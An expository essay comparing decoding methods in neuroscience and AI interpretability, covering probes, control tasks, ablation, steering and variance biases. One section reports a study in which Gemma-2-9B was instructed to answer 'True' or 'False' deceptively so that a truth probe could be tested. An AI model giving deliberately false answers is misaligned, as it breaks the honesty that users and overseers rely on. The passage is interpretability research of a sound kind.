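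The accuracy expected by chance depends on which labels researchers choose. It is 50 per cent for "cat" against "dog" and 10 per cent for ten animals, but nobody knows the full set of distinctions that a brain region makes. *Lessons From Deep Neural Networks for Studying the Coding Principles* warns that above-chance accuracy can therefore lead researchers to overestimate how well a region represents a feature.

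A decoder can give a large weight to a measurement that carries no information about the stimulus, as Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) describe in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*. Suppose one cell's response is s + n, where s is the stimulus and n is noise, and another cell's response is n alone. Subtracting the second response from the first leaves exactly s, so the best decoder has weights (1, −1), even though the second response is unrelated to the stimulus. A decoding direction therefore depends both on the concept and on what else is varying, which in a language model includes every other concept that affects the same activation.

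### What new conditions can rule out

Held-out trials may still closely resemble the training trials. Kriegeskorte and Douglas consider a decoder that has learned to distinguish one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog. It should also work on new responses to the same two photographs, even if they are recorded from the retina, which has no category of cats. Adding photographs does not help if the same ones appear in training and testing, since the decoder has enough weights to fit each one individually.

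Testing on different cats and dogs rules this out, but it does not show which features separate the two groups. The decoder might depend on the shape of the ears, for example. To find out, researchers could test the same decoder on artificial images that have only some of the differences between cats and dogs.

A more demanding test is to change the format between training and testing. *Format-dependent and format-independent representation of sequential and simultaneous numerosity* reports such a test using recordings from crows. A decoder was trained on responses to items shown one after another, then tested on responses to items shown all at once. It was right 42.8 per cent of the time, compared with 43.1 per cent on held-out trials in the original format and 25 per cent by chance. Accuracy was modest, but it barely fell when the format changed, so the decoder is unlikely to have depended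 on some visual detail of one format.

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a general measure in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. Their monkeys saw one of four images on each trial and had to either release a button or keep holding it. Every 50 to 70 trials, without warning, the correct responses and the rewards switched for all four images. Each set of rules was a context, and no image showed which context applied. The monkeys still inferred the context. After experiencing the switch with one or more images, they performed above chance the first time the others appeared after the switch.

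Decoding the context from brain activity does not show that the brain stores it as a variable. It might just store each combination of circumstances separately. Here are two possible codes for four conditions:

| Condition | One cell per condition | Two shared variables |
|---|---|---|
| Context 1, reward | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Context 1, no reward | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Context 2, reward | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (−1, 1) |
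| Context 2, no reward | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (−1, −1) |

A decoder trained on all four conditions succeeds with either code. For the code with one cell per condition, the weights (1, 1, −1, −1) give a positive reading in context 1 and a negative reading in context 2. Testing the decoder on held-out trials from the same conditions will not reveal any problem.

Suppose we train the decoder only on the rewarded conditions. With one cell per condition, its weights are proportional to (1, 0, −1, 0), which give 0 for both unrewarded conditions, so it performs at chance on them. With two shared variables, it learns the direction (1, 0), which also gives the correct context in the unrewarded conditions. Bernardi and colleagues call the decoder's accuracy on conditions left out of training *cross-condition generalisation performance*. They average it over the possible choices of training and test conditions,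 and call a variable abstract if the average differs significantly from what they would expect if the conditions were at random locations.

This test excludes many decoding successes. There are 35 ways to divide the full experiment's eight conditions into two groups of four. If a separate cell responded to each condition, a linear decoder could learn all 35 divisions, most of which are arbitrary. Successfully decoding context would then be no evidence that the brain treats context differently from the arbitrary groupings.

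Bernardi and colleagues found that the hippocampus and two regions of prefrontal cortex represented several variables in an abstract format, while many other groupings could still be decoded. They found the same combination in simulated neural networks. The two can occur together because moving the points some way off a perfect square lets a decoder separate more groupings while keeping the shared directions usable.

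Cross-condition generalisation is good evidence for a shared direction, but it can't show whether the units are directions or single cells. Rotating the second code so that each cell mixes context with reward would leave the score unchanged. Generalisation also can't show that the network uses the direction. In the earlier example, where the activation was (3c, c) and the next layer used only the second number, a decoder trained on the first number would generalise perfectly to any new condition.

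### When the probe does the work

A flexible enough decoder can compute a concept that the system itself never computed. If someone trained a deep image classifier on the activity of the retina, it could learn to recognise cats, but the recognition would happen in the classifier rather than in the retina. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) points out that neuroscientists have avoided nonlinear decoders for this reason when they want to know what a brain region represents.

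Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed *control tasks* to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. If the real task is labelling words by part of speech, the control task gives each word a random label and keeps it the same each time the word appears, so "dog" might always count as a verb. The language model cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them, using the information about each word's identity that activations normally contain.

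A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task with random labels. A probe that scores 97 per cent on parts of speech and 92 per cent on the control task has a selectivity of only 5 points, and could have done much of the real task by memorising words. The same 97 per cent would be far more impressive if the probe scored 70 per cent on the control task.

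Ordinary shuffling would not reveal this problem, because it gives different occurrences of "dog" different labels. The probe then has no consistent labels to memorise, and even a very flexible one falls to chance accuracy. A control task gives every occurrence of a word the same random label, so a probe can learn the labels.

Hewitt and Liang found that the choice of measure can change the conclusion. In ELMo, an early language model, probes identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from the first layer than from the second, but they were substantially more selective on the second. Someone using accuracy alone to find where the model processes grammar would have chosen the wrong layer.

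A selective probe can still pick up information that later layers do not use. Low selectivity also does not show that the information is missing, because a probe that can memorise words may not have relied on memorisation.

### The decoder's dictum

If a decoder passes all of these tests, many neuroscientists would conclude that the activity represents the concept. This inference relies on what Ritchie and colleagues call the *decoder's dictum*, the principle that being able to decode information from a pattern of neural activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. They cite influential experiments and reviews that state or imply the dictum, and argue that it is false.

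The dictum rests on the reasonable idea that a representation should carry information in a form that the rest of the system can use. To a first approximation, a neuron responds to a weighted sum of its inputs, which is also what a linear decoder calculates. Kriegeskorte and Douglas defend the dictum carefully, arguing that linear decodability indicates that a later neuron *could* read the information if it received input from enough of the pattern.

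Requiring a decoder to be linear limits what it can find. The retina's activity contains all the information the visual system will get from a photograph of a cat, but no weighted sum of that activity will reliably separate cats from dogs. The case for linear decoders is even stronger in artificial networks, because the next layer usually receives the whole activation and can compute the same weighted sum.

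But even if a neuron could have the decoder's weights, there may be no neuron that does. Ritchie and colleagues call linear decoders "informationally greedy" because they use any difference between conditions that improves their accuracy, whether or not the brain uses it. Their best examples come from brain areas whose cells neuroscientists already understand fairly well. Seymour and colleagues (2009) decoded visual motion from brain scans with 86 per cent accuracy in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, but only 65 per cent in MT. Yet most cells in MT encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion at all. A later study attributed the difference in accuracy to a directional bias in the scans of early visual areas.

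Low decoding accuracy can be just as misleading as high accuracy. Dubois and colleagues (2015) could not decode face identity from scans of one part of the monkey brain, although single-cell recordings show that cells there distinguish faces well.

Greedy decoders are a problem even in artificial networks, where researchers can read activations exactly instead of relying on brain scanners. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) studied small networks whose task included reporting the value of one of their inputs. Before any training, a linear decoder could recover this input from the second-to-last layer with at least 98 per cent accuracy, because the random weights had passed it on.

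An untrained network is therefore a useful baseline. If a probe does as well on random weights as on trained ones, its success is not evidence of what the network has learned. The baseline should matter less for a concept that takes several steps to compute. When training makes such a concept linearly readable, it is reasonable to suspect that later layers use it, because something in training led to the extra computation, though the result could still be a by-product. The dictum is too strong as a general rule, but decoding is better evidence for some concepts than for others.

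Ritchie and colleagues propose to repair the inference from decoding to representation by connecting the structure of brain activity to behaviour. A person's behaviour, unlike a decoder's accuracy, depends on how the brain uses its own signals. They want a psychological model to predict the behaviour from the arrangement of the activity patterns, because a correlation with behaviour is not enough. Information in a format the brain cannot use may still correlate with the information it does use.

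One such model says that people take longer over borderline cases. Applied to a decoder, it predicts that reaction times should be longer when activity is close to the decision boundary, with distance measured as

$$\frac{|w\cdot h+b|}{\|w\|}.$$

Carlson, Ritchie and colleagues found this pattern when people categorised objects. Sha and colleagues (2015) asked people to judge how similar various animals and objects were, and compared those judgements with the similarities between the patterns of brain activity that the animals and objects evoked. The patterns that matched best lay along a gradual scale of animacy rather than in two distinct groups, which a yes-or-no decoder for "animate" would not have shown.

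These results make it much less likely that the information is in the wrong format, but they don't rule out an unused copy in the right format. If c in the two-number example could take any value from 0 to 1, the unused coordinate would predict every behaviour that depended on c. Ritchie and colleagues themselves say the existing results aren't enough to draw conclusions about representation.

### Different codes that fit the same data

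Decoding can succeed even when the researcher is wrong about which features are encoded. Popov, Ostarek and Tenison (2017), in *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations*, showed this with the numbers from 0 to 99,999. They treated each number's 17 binary digits as simulated brain activity, and its five decimal digits as the features that a researcher believes the brain encodes. They trained a linear regression on 90 per cent of the numbers to predict the binary digits from the decimal ones, then tried to identify the remaining numbers.

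For each test number, they ranked all 10,000 candidates by how closely each candidate's binary digits matched the prediction. On average, the correct number ranked above about 70 per cent of the candidates, compared with 50 per cent by chance. This "brain" contains only binary digits, though a researcher might conclude that it encodes decimal ones.

The regression works because the two codes are systematically related. The highest binary digit is 1 for every number from 65,536 upwards, so it is always 0 when the first of the five decimal digits is 5 or less and always 1 when that digit is 7 or more. The lowest binary digit depends only on whether the last decimal digit is odd, which a linear regression can hardly predict. Examining the errors would therefore reveal the binary code, but a single overall accuracy score hides them. In *Practices and pitfalls in inferring neural representations*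 (Popov, Ostarek and Tenison, 2018), the same researchers obtained high accuracy in three simulations with mismatched codes.

The distinction matters because different codes require different operations. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) give the example of a cash register, which could add prices in decimal, binary or Roman numerals and reach the same totals by different steps. Decimal addition carries when a column exceeds nine, and binary addition when it exceeds one, so a researcher who assumed the wrong code would look for steps that never occur.

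The choice of directions is similarly ambiguous. If weighted sums of two features f₁ and f₂ explain a set of responses, then weighted sums of f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂ explain them equally well. Kriegeskorte and Douglas, following Diedrichsen, use the term *feature fallacy* for treating a good fit as evidence for the particular features one chose. Penalizing the weights narrows the choice but still leaves infinitely many equivalent sets of features.

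### Different labels that fit the same data

The labels used to train a decoder can be as ambiguous as the code. In *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, Gessell, Geib and De Brigard imagine a neuroscientist who scans people while they look at pictures of living and non-living things. She trains a successful decoder but dies before reporting it. A colleague finds the scans and the pictures without the labels, notices that the pictures divide into small and large things, and trains an equally successful decoder for size. If all the living things happen to be small and all the non-living things large, the two decoders are the same.

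Gessell and colleagues think that something like this has happened in practice. Haxby and colleagues (2001) distinguished faces, cats, bottles and other objects using activity in the ventral temporal cortex. Later studies by Konkle and others found that activity in much the same area also varies with an object's real size and whether it is animate. So activity that seems to represent bottles might instead represent small, inanimate things.

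Testing a decoder on large animals and small tools would show whether it distinguishes living things or small things. Gessell and colleagues agree that this is the best response in practice, but argue that some further label could always coincide with the one the researcher chose. That is true of experiments in general, so it is a good reason to test decoders on varied material but not a special reason to distrust decoding. AI researchers can do such tests easily because they can run a network on as many inputs as they like.

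Suppose activity in response to a cow falls on the "non-living" side of the boundary. The brain has misrepresented the cow if the pattern represents being alive, but has correctly registered that the cow is large if the pattern represents size. Because of this ambiguity, we cannot tell whether an error has occurred without already knowing what the pattern represents. This is a difficulty for Harding's criterion that a representation must be capable of misrepresenting.

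Another of their objections applies directly to methods that AI researchers use. A decoder trained to tell dogs from cats learns only how they differ, so it ignores what they share, such as being alive. If dogs are friendlier than cats in the training data, it may confidently classify a teddy bear as a dog. If its output is roughly the evidence for a dog minus the evidence for a cat, it might give the same result for a rabbit that resembles both equally (0.8 − 0.8 = 0) and a brick that resembles neither (0 − 0 = 0).

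Subtracting the average activation for one concept from the average for another gives a direction with the same defect. Adding a third, neutral class helps to distinguish "both" from "neither", but researchers then need to know what the neutral examples have in common.

Gessell and colleagues also warn against drawing conclusions when a decoder fails. It may fail because the researchers chose unsuitable pictures, because the information needs a nonlinear readout, or because the measurements are too coarse. A typical voxel, the smallest volume that a brain scan resolves, is 3 millimetres across and contains about 630,000 neurons. Gessell and colleagues conclude that decoding alone cannot provide conclusive evidence of representation, and that researchers will probably also need interventions and better theories.

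### Black and white, mine and yours

Coarse measurement is not a problem in artificial networks, but a poor choice of labels can still make a decoder fail. The best-known example is the Othello network Othello-GPT. Linear probes did poorly at classifying stones as black or white, and Lee and colleagues observe that one could easily have taken this as evidence that the network stored the board nonlinearly. Yet linear probes for "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, were right 99 per cent of the time.

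The two pairs of labels are easy to convert into each other if one knows whose turn it is:

| Stone on the square | Player to move | Whose stone |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | Mine |
| Black | White | Yours |
| White | Black | Yours |
| White | White | Mine |

Write m = 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and t = 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The colour is then the product mt, which is 1 for black and −1 for white. Suppose that the activation gives a linear probe access to m and t but not to their product. The probe's reading is

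$$am+dt+b$$

for some weights a and d and an offset b. For the two black cases the readings are a + d + b and −a − d + b, which add up to 2b. For the two white cases they are −a + d + b and a − d + b, which also add up to 2b. No threshold can put both black readings above both white ones, because their sum would then have to be larger. The network could thus have complete information about the colour of every stone while a linear probe for colour failed. (The actual probes probably did better than an even guess partly because they also had to recognise empty squares, which are empty whoever is to move.)

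The labels "mine" and "yours" make sense for a network that has to predict legal moves for alternating players, because the same rule then applies to both. These labels would have been hard to guess from the usual written rules, which refer to black and white. In a less familiar domain, researchers might never think of the labels that match the network's variables.

Even an obvious label may be ambiguous. Lee and colleagues point out that one study of gender in language models used pairs such as "king" and "queen", while another looked for gender bias in sentences about nurses. Two probes with the same name may therefore detect different things, so success with one is weak evidence about the other.

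### Features that take up little variance

When researchers don't know which labels to use, they often look for the largest patterns in the activity. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether size is a good guide to importance. They trained networks on 32 binary inputs to report two features at once:

$$f_{\text{easy}}=A,\qquad f_{\text{hard}}=(W+X+Y+Z)\bmod 2.$$

The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard feature was 1 if an odd number of four other inputs were 1, and 0 otherwise. The remaining 27 inputs affected neither feature. The trained networks output both features without error on new inputs, and the final layer produced each output by linearly classifying the activation before it.

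The researchers then measured how much of the variance in that activation a linear regression could predict from each feature alone. Lampinen and colleagues report in their later essay that the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard feature only about 5 per cent. The network performed both tasks equally well despite this difference.

A toy example shows how this affects standard methods. Let a and b be independent features, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. Suppose the activation is (10a, b), and the final layer multiplies the first number by 0.1 and the second by 1. The layer recovers both features exactly, but a accounts for about 99 per cent (100/101) of the activation's variance.

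*Principal component analysis* finds the directions along which activations vary most. Here the first component is a's coordinate, and a researcher who kept only the components needed to explain 95 per cent of the variance would discard b, which is half of what the network computes. In the real networks, a plot of the first two components showed two distinct clusters for the easy feature and hardly any effect of the hard one.

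Regression has a similar problem. Predicting the toy activations from *a* alone gives a nearly perfect fit, and adding *b* improves it by only one percentage point. When researchers train a decoder, the penalty on large weights can also make *b* harder to recover. Recovering *a* takes a weight of 0.1 and recovering *b* takes a weight of 1, so the squared-weight penalty is 100 times larger for *b*.

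*Representational similarity analysis* compares two systems by checking whether the same pairs of inputs are close together or far apart in both. In the toy activation, changing *a* moves the point by 20 and changing *b* moves it by 2, so the comparison mostly reflects *a*. Lampinen and colleagues found that a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on the hard one. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard tasks resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs, so the systems with the most similar activity were not the ones doing the most similar computations.

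To check that the less prominent feature mattered, the researchers predicted the activations with the feature present and with it absent, then added or subtracted multiples of the difference. They could reverse the network's answer for either feature on every test input without changing its answer for the other, as long as they did not push extremely far along the hard feature's direction. The hard feature needed a smaller push than the easy one. Likewise, in the toy version, reversing b takes a move of 2 and reversing a takes a move of 20. A feature's small share of the variance can therefore mean that it is easier to disturb rather than less important.

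Part of the difference came from the order in which networks learned the features. They learned the easy feature almost immediately, and its share of the variance kept growing while they learned the hard one. Training a network on the hard feature first reduced the difference but did not eliminate it.

The other part arose because a nonlinear feature can be computed in several ways. For example, a network can compute whether exactly one of X and Y is 1 by checking that at least one is but not both, or by checking separately for "X without Y" and "Y without X". These methods produce different intermediate results, which also account for some of the variance. When the researchers trained on the hard feature first and counted all activity that depended on its four inputs, the gap disappeared. The 5 per cent figure therefore understates how much of the activity helps to compute the hard feature.

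These were small networks on artificial tasks, although similar biases appeared in transformers, which also tended to give more variance to features they had to output earlier in a sequence. The bias does not always favour simple features. Some image classifiers gave more variance to colour, which was the easiest to learn, but ResNets, which have connections that skip layers, gave more to shape, which was the slowest to learn. So researchers can't correct for the bias by assuming simple features are always too prominent.

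Ignoring variance and treating every direction equally doesn't solve the problem either, because most directions may be noise. In Lampinen and colleagues' example, the final layer had two outputs, so it could read at most two dimensions of the activation before it, and the rest had no effect on the network's answers. A supervised probe would have found the hard feature easily, but only if someone had thought to look for it.

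Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible and then checking which parts the known features fail to explain. In their experiment, anyone who tested the network's second output would have noticed that the easy feature could not explain it. This is good advice, but it is hard to apply to a language model because nobody has a complete list of what the model can do.

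### Computing with encrypted numbers

A variable can be essential to a computation and still be almost impossible to decode. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme example of *homomorphic encryption*, a way to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it first.

A simple scheme for adding encrypted digits illustrates the idea. We encrypt a digit by adding a secret random key and keeping only the last digit of the result. With the keys 9 and 5, the digits 3 and 4 become 2 and 9. Adding these gives 11, and we keep the last digit, 1. To decrypt it, we subtract the sum of the keys, 14, modulo 10, which gives 7, the sum of 3 and 4.

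If every key is random and used only once, each encrypted digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, whatever the original was. A decoder that sees one encrypted digit but not its key can't exceed 10 per cent accuracy, however flexible it is and however much data it has. The machine doing the addition still handles the right quantities at every step. Fully homomorphic encryption uses much more complicated methods that also allow multiplication, and so any calculation built from additions and multiplications. In these schemes, the encrypted data may completely determine the original, but extracting it without the key would take an impractical amount of computation.

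A system can compute with a variable without storing it in a form that a linear probe, or any practical decoder, can read. Failure to decode a variable therefore never proves that the system doesn't use it.

The example does not show that trained networks are likely to use hidden codes. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar computational demands may push brains and artificial networks towards simpler formats. There is also no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce encrypted variables, since later layers would need extra computation to recover them. A language model would also have to undo any such encryption before its last step, because it scores each possible next word with a dot product.

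## Whether the network uses the direction that a probe finds

Since decoding alone cannot settle whether later layers use a direction, researchers change the activation along it and see what happens to the output.

### Removing, adding and swapping

To ablate a direction v, which has length one, researchers subtract the activation's component along it:

$$h'=h-(h\cdot v)\,v.$$

For the activation (2, 5) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 5.2, so they subtract (3.12, 4.16), which leaves (−1.12, 0.84). The value along v is now zero, and everything at right angles to v stays the same. Steering adds αv instead, for some chosen strength α. A swap gives the activation the value that another input's activation, h*, has along v:

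$$h'=h+(h^{*}\cdot v-h\cdot v)\,v.$$

Setting an activation's value along v to zero can do more than remove the concept. Suppose the value is 100 without the concept and 101 with it. Setting it to zero shifts every activation by at least 100, although the concept changes the value by only 1. Later layers may then make errors because they normally receive values of about 100. Setting the value to its average instead avoids this problem.

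Almost any large change to an activation will disturb the output, so researchers compare the effects of steering along or ablating a probe's direction with the effects of doing the same to random directions. For steering, moving the same distance along a random direction is a fair comparison. Ablating a random direction, however, usually changes the activation very little, because the direction is almost at right angles to the activation, while ablating a probe's direction may change it much more. An *energy-matched* control therefore scales up the change along the random direction until it is as large as the change from ablating the probe's direction.

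Ablation tests whether a component is *necessary* for a behaviour. Steering tests whether changing the component is *sufficient* to change the behaviour. The answers can differ, for example if a network stores the same concept in two places, a and b. Let both be 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and consider two ways in which a later neuron might combine them:

| The neuron fires when | Concept present, a removed | Concept absent, 1 added to a |
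|---|---|---|
| a + b > 0.5 | It still fires | It fires |
| a + b > 1.5 | It stops firing | It stays silent |

The neuron uses a in both cases. With the lower threshold, b serves as a backup, so ablating a has no effect and only steering shows that the neuron uses a. With the higher threshold, only ablation shows this.

### Silencing and stimulating motion cells

Salzman, Britten and Newsome tested sufficiency by electrically stimulating area MT, which biased monkeys' reports of motion. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes this experiment alongside a test of necessity. The monkeys watched a patch of dots, some of which moved together while the rest moved at random, and reported the common direction by looking at one of two lights.

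To test whether the monkey needed MT to judge motion, the experimenters injected a neurotoxin into MT on one side of its brain. The next day, the monkey needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to judge their direction in the opposite half of its visual field. Its judgements in the other half did not change, nor did its ability to tell the orientation of faint stripes.

The injection destroyed only 2 to 3 square millimetres of cortex, and the monkey recovered within a week, so a test at that point would have found no deficit. When the experimenters destroyed all of MT on one side in another monkey, the deficit shrank after the first week but was permanent. Newsome and colleagues infer that pathways outside MT accounted for part of the recovery.

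MT probably contributes information about the direction of motion, not just general excitation to another area that works out the direction. The lesion results fit either explanation. But stimulating MT cells shifted the monkeys' reports towards those cells' preferred direction, and general excitation would not favour that direction over its opposite.

The stimulating current pushes activity along a direction in the space of firing rates, with positive entries for the stimulated cells and roughly zero for the others. The experiment is excellent evidence that the brain uses these cells' activity, but it does not establish whether the unit of computation is the single cell or the population.

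### Activity that cancels before the muscles

Activity in motor cortex can be decodable without immediately affecting the muscles. In *Cortical activity in the null space*, Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014) recorded from motor and premotor cortex while monkeys could see where to reach but had to wait for a signal to move. These areas project to the spinal cord, and their activity already varied with the coming movement, but muscle activity barely changed.

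Suppose a monkey's muscle receives the sum of two cells' firing rates, each 10 impulses per second at rest. The rates become 15 and 5 while the monkey prepares to reach left, and 5 and 15 while it prepares to reach right. A decoder can use the difference between the rates to distinguish the two reaches, but the muscle receives 20 impulses per second in every case. Kaufman and colleagues found that preparatory activity cancels out in much this way. Neuroscientists call such patterns *output-null*, and patterns that affect the muscles *output-potent*.

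*The roles of monkey M1 neuron classes in movement preparation and execution* suggests that this arrangement could make a separate gate of inhibitory cells unnecessary. Lebedev (2017), commenting on the later work, objects that it appears to contradict some earlier results. In the older account, activity during the wait is a weak version of the activity that produces movement. The sum in the example would then rise during the wait, but not enough to move the muscle. To decide between the accounts, researchers must correctly estimate from recordings which patterns drive the muscles.

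Output-null activity can still be useful. *Preparatory activity and the expansive null-space* (2024), a review, describes it as essential to the overall computation. In the example, when the signal to move arrives, connections within the cortex could turn the difference between the two cells into a change in their sum. Erasing the difference during the wait would have no immediate effect on the muscles, but it would erase the plan. Whether a variable seems to matter can therefore depend on when the experimenter measures the effect.

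### The parts of a truth probe

Experimenters can intervene precisely in a language model because they can rerun the same input with one exact change. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using a probe for whether a statement is true. They told Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer "True" or "False" deceptively, and studied its activations at layer 20 just before the answer. Given one true and one false statement, the probe ranked them correctly about 98 per cent of the time.

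They used a sparse autoencoder to split each activation into 16,384 possible features, where feature i has a direction dᵢ and a strength fᵢ. This also splits the reading of the probe, whose weights are w:

$$w\cdot h\approx\sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i).$$

They ranked the features by the size of w·dᵢ, and again by how much a small change in fᵢ would shift the model's output toward "True" or "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists, though chance would produce fewer than one. They then subtracted different groups of features from the activation and counted how often the answer flipped.

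Removing 16 features near the top of both lists flipped 13 per cent of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 per cent. Removing equal-sized groups of features near the top of the probe's list only flipped 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones did.

The gap was smaller when the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half. Ablating the shared features then flipped 12 per cent of answers, and ablating the probe-only features flipped 8.5 per cent. Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features partly for their influence on the output. That can't fully explain why these features flipped more answers, because the features with the greatest estimated influence flipped only about 5 per cent.

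Removing the shared features did not make the model more honest. In a sample of 800 statements, it changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent. These features seem to push the answer towards "True" whether or not the statement is true.

Despite the paper's title, the model does not ignore the probe direction, since removing all of it flipped 18 per cent of answers. Removing 16 features flipped nearly as many when they were chosen by how much they contributed to the probe's reading, rather than by w·dᵢ alone. The experiment shows that the probe's weights alone are not enough to tell which parts of a direction matter.

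### False premises in Minerva

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, report that Minerva-7B, a model trained mainly on Italian and English, often accepted false premises in questions, such as "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" They collected 25 prompts on which the model accepted a falsehood even though they could read the correct word from its later layers.

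Ablating the direction for the false word in layers 19 to 29 restored the correct answer on 11 of the 25 prompts and made 3 answers worse. Ablating a random direction, the direction for an unrelated word, or the direction for the correct word restored none. Davide and Collovà also trained a probe on 640 other prompts to distinguish true premises from false ones. Ablating the probe's direction in the same layers restored none of the 25 answers and changed only 3 outputs.

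They conclude that a decodable direction need not control what the model writes. That is right in general, but this experiment supports it only weakly. The probe was most accurate at layer 10, at 77 per cent, and they ablated the direction in later layers, where the probe's accuracy was about 61 per cent. If the model had already used the information before those layers, the ablation would have come too late to change what it wrote.

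A more serious problem is that the model had already failed to correct the user on all 25 prompts. If the model uses this direction to notice that a premise is false, removing the direction should make it *less* likely to correct the user. Removal should therefore restore no corrections, even if the model relies heavily on the direction. A better test would ablate the direction on prompts where the model rejects the falsehood, or steer along it on prompts where the model accepts the falsehood.

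The success of the false word's direction is also less surprising given that ablating such a direction mostly makes a word harder for the model to produce. Ablating the vector that the model uses to score that word at its last step worked about as well, restoring 12 answers against the direction's 13 on an automatic count. When Davide and Collovà ablated the directions for correct words, the model failed to produce the word on 99 of 116 prompts, and described the Mona Lisa as the work of "an Italian artist named Italian painter".

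### Paper losses and risky bets

People take different risks after a loss that exists only on paper than after one they have settled, which economists call the *realization effect*. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, looked for the basis of this effect in Gemma 3 4B. They averaged the difference in the model's layer-18 activations across 756 matched pairs of prompts, where one prompt in each pair had a paper outcome and the other a realised outcome. The resulting direction also separated the two kinds of outcome in new prompts.

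They then steered the model along this direction on 648 prompts that asked it to choose a bet from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. The median change in both the bet and the risk level was zero at every steering strength. The average bet rose slightly whichever way they pushed, by 12 francs when they pushed towards "paper" and by 7 francs when they pushed equally hard towards "realised". If the direction controlled risk-taking, one push should have raised the average bet and the other should have lowered it.

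As a check, they asked the model to label each outcome as paper or realised. Steering towards "realised" raised the share of that label from 14 to 20 per cent, and steering away lowered it to 12 per cent. Some of these prompts contained the instructions twice by mistake. Without steering, the model's labels were right only 52 per cent of the time, close to chance.

A model that can barely sort these outcomes when asked is unlikely to base its bets on the difference between them, so this is a plausible case of a concept that an observer can decode but the model hardly uses. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers steered only at the last position in the text, and attention could still carry the original information from earlier positions.

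### A difference too small to change the answer

Even a direction that strongly affects some internal comparison may not change the model's output. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions with evidence that contradicted common sense, such as a statement that smoking prevents lung cancer. About 97 per cent of the time, a probe recovered the answer that the evidence supported, but the models gave that answer only about half the time.

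In Qwen2.5-7B, Ding and Zhang found a direction that distinguishes questions about whether A causes B from questions about whether B causes A. They measured how much the model's next-word probabilities differed between 30 such pairs, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Erasing the direction at layer 27 reduced the average divergence by 96 per cent, while erasing random directions left it essentially unchanged. But changing the value along the direction on the questions that contradicted common sense moved accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points.

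These findings are compatible because the divergence was only 0.17 before erasure. A model that gives "Yes" a probability of 95 per cent for one question and 73 per cent for the other produces a divergence of about that size, although it answers "Yes" to both. Erasing the direction would remove nearly all of this difference without changing either answer.

Ding and Zhang call the failed swap a "finite-power null", meaning that their sample and the size of their intervention can't rule out a smaller effect. Copying the entire activation from another question corrected 57 per cent of the 42 wrong answers they tried. But they copied it at layer 27, near the end of the 28-layer model, so this comes close to copying the other question's answer.

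### Where decoding and effect meet

Decoding and causal effect sometimes go together, although they don't in the best-known of these cases. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, found both in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images. They subtracted the average embedding of image tokens from the average embedding of text tokens to get a single direction, then ablated it while the model answered text-only questions.

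At layer 5, this lowered accuracy by 27.6 percentage points, from 42.0 to 14.4 per cent, on a navigation task in which the model reads a list of steps and turns and says whether they lead back to the start. The same intervention raised accuracy at evaluating logical expressions by 5.6 points. None of 101 random directions produced as large a difference in effect between the two tasks. A probe that used only the value along this direction also told navigation prompts from logical ones with 100 per cent accuracy at layer 5.

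The effect depends on which direction is removed, not just on how much of the activation is removed. When Zhang and colleagues ablated the direction throughout the first eight layers, performance fell 15.2 points more on the navigation task than on the logic task. For 20 energy-matched random directions, this difference averaged −1.9 points and never reached 15.2. Ablating the same direction in LLaMA-7B, a related model trained only on text, lowered navigation accuracy by just 2 points, which suggests that Chameleon acquired this dependence when it learned to process images.

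The ablation may not remove spatial reasoning in particular. The navigation questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that could no longer reason about space and was guessing should be right about half the time, not 14 per cent of the time. The ablation must either reverse many answers or stop the model from giving usable ones. In another model, Emu3, accuracy fell from 41.6 per cent to zero. Chameleon could still answer some questions in the logic task, but those answers are "True" or "False" rather than "Yes" or "No".

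The decoding result is also weaker than 100 per cent sounds. Navigation prompts and logical expressions use different words, so even random directions can often tell them apart. Similar tests on two other models gave quite different combinations:

| Model | Accuracy at identifying the task | Compared with random directions | Extra loss on the spatial task after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B, layer 5 | 100% | At most 1.0 standard deviation above | 33 points |
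| BAGEL, pathway for understanding images | 73% | 2.7 standard deviations above | None detected |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, layer 8 | 54% | 1.5 standard deviations below | 78 points |

The last column is the change on the control task minus the change on the spatial task, which for Qwen3-VL-8B was about coloured objects. In that model, the direction with a very large effect identified the task less accurately than a typical random direction, so choosing directions by decoding accuracy would have missed it.

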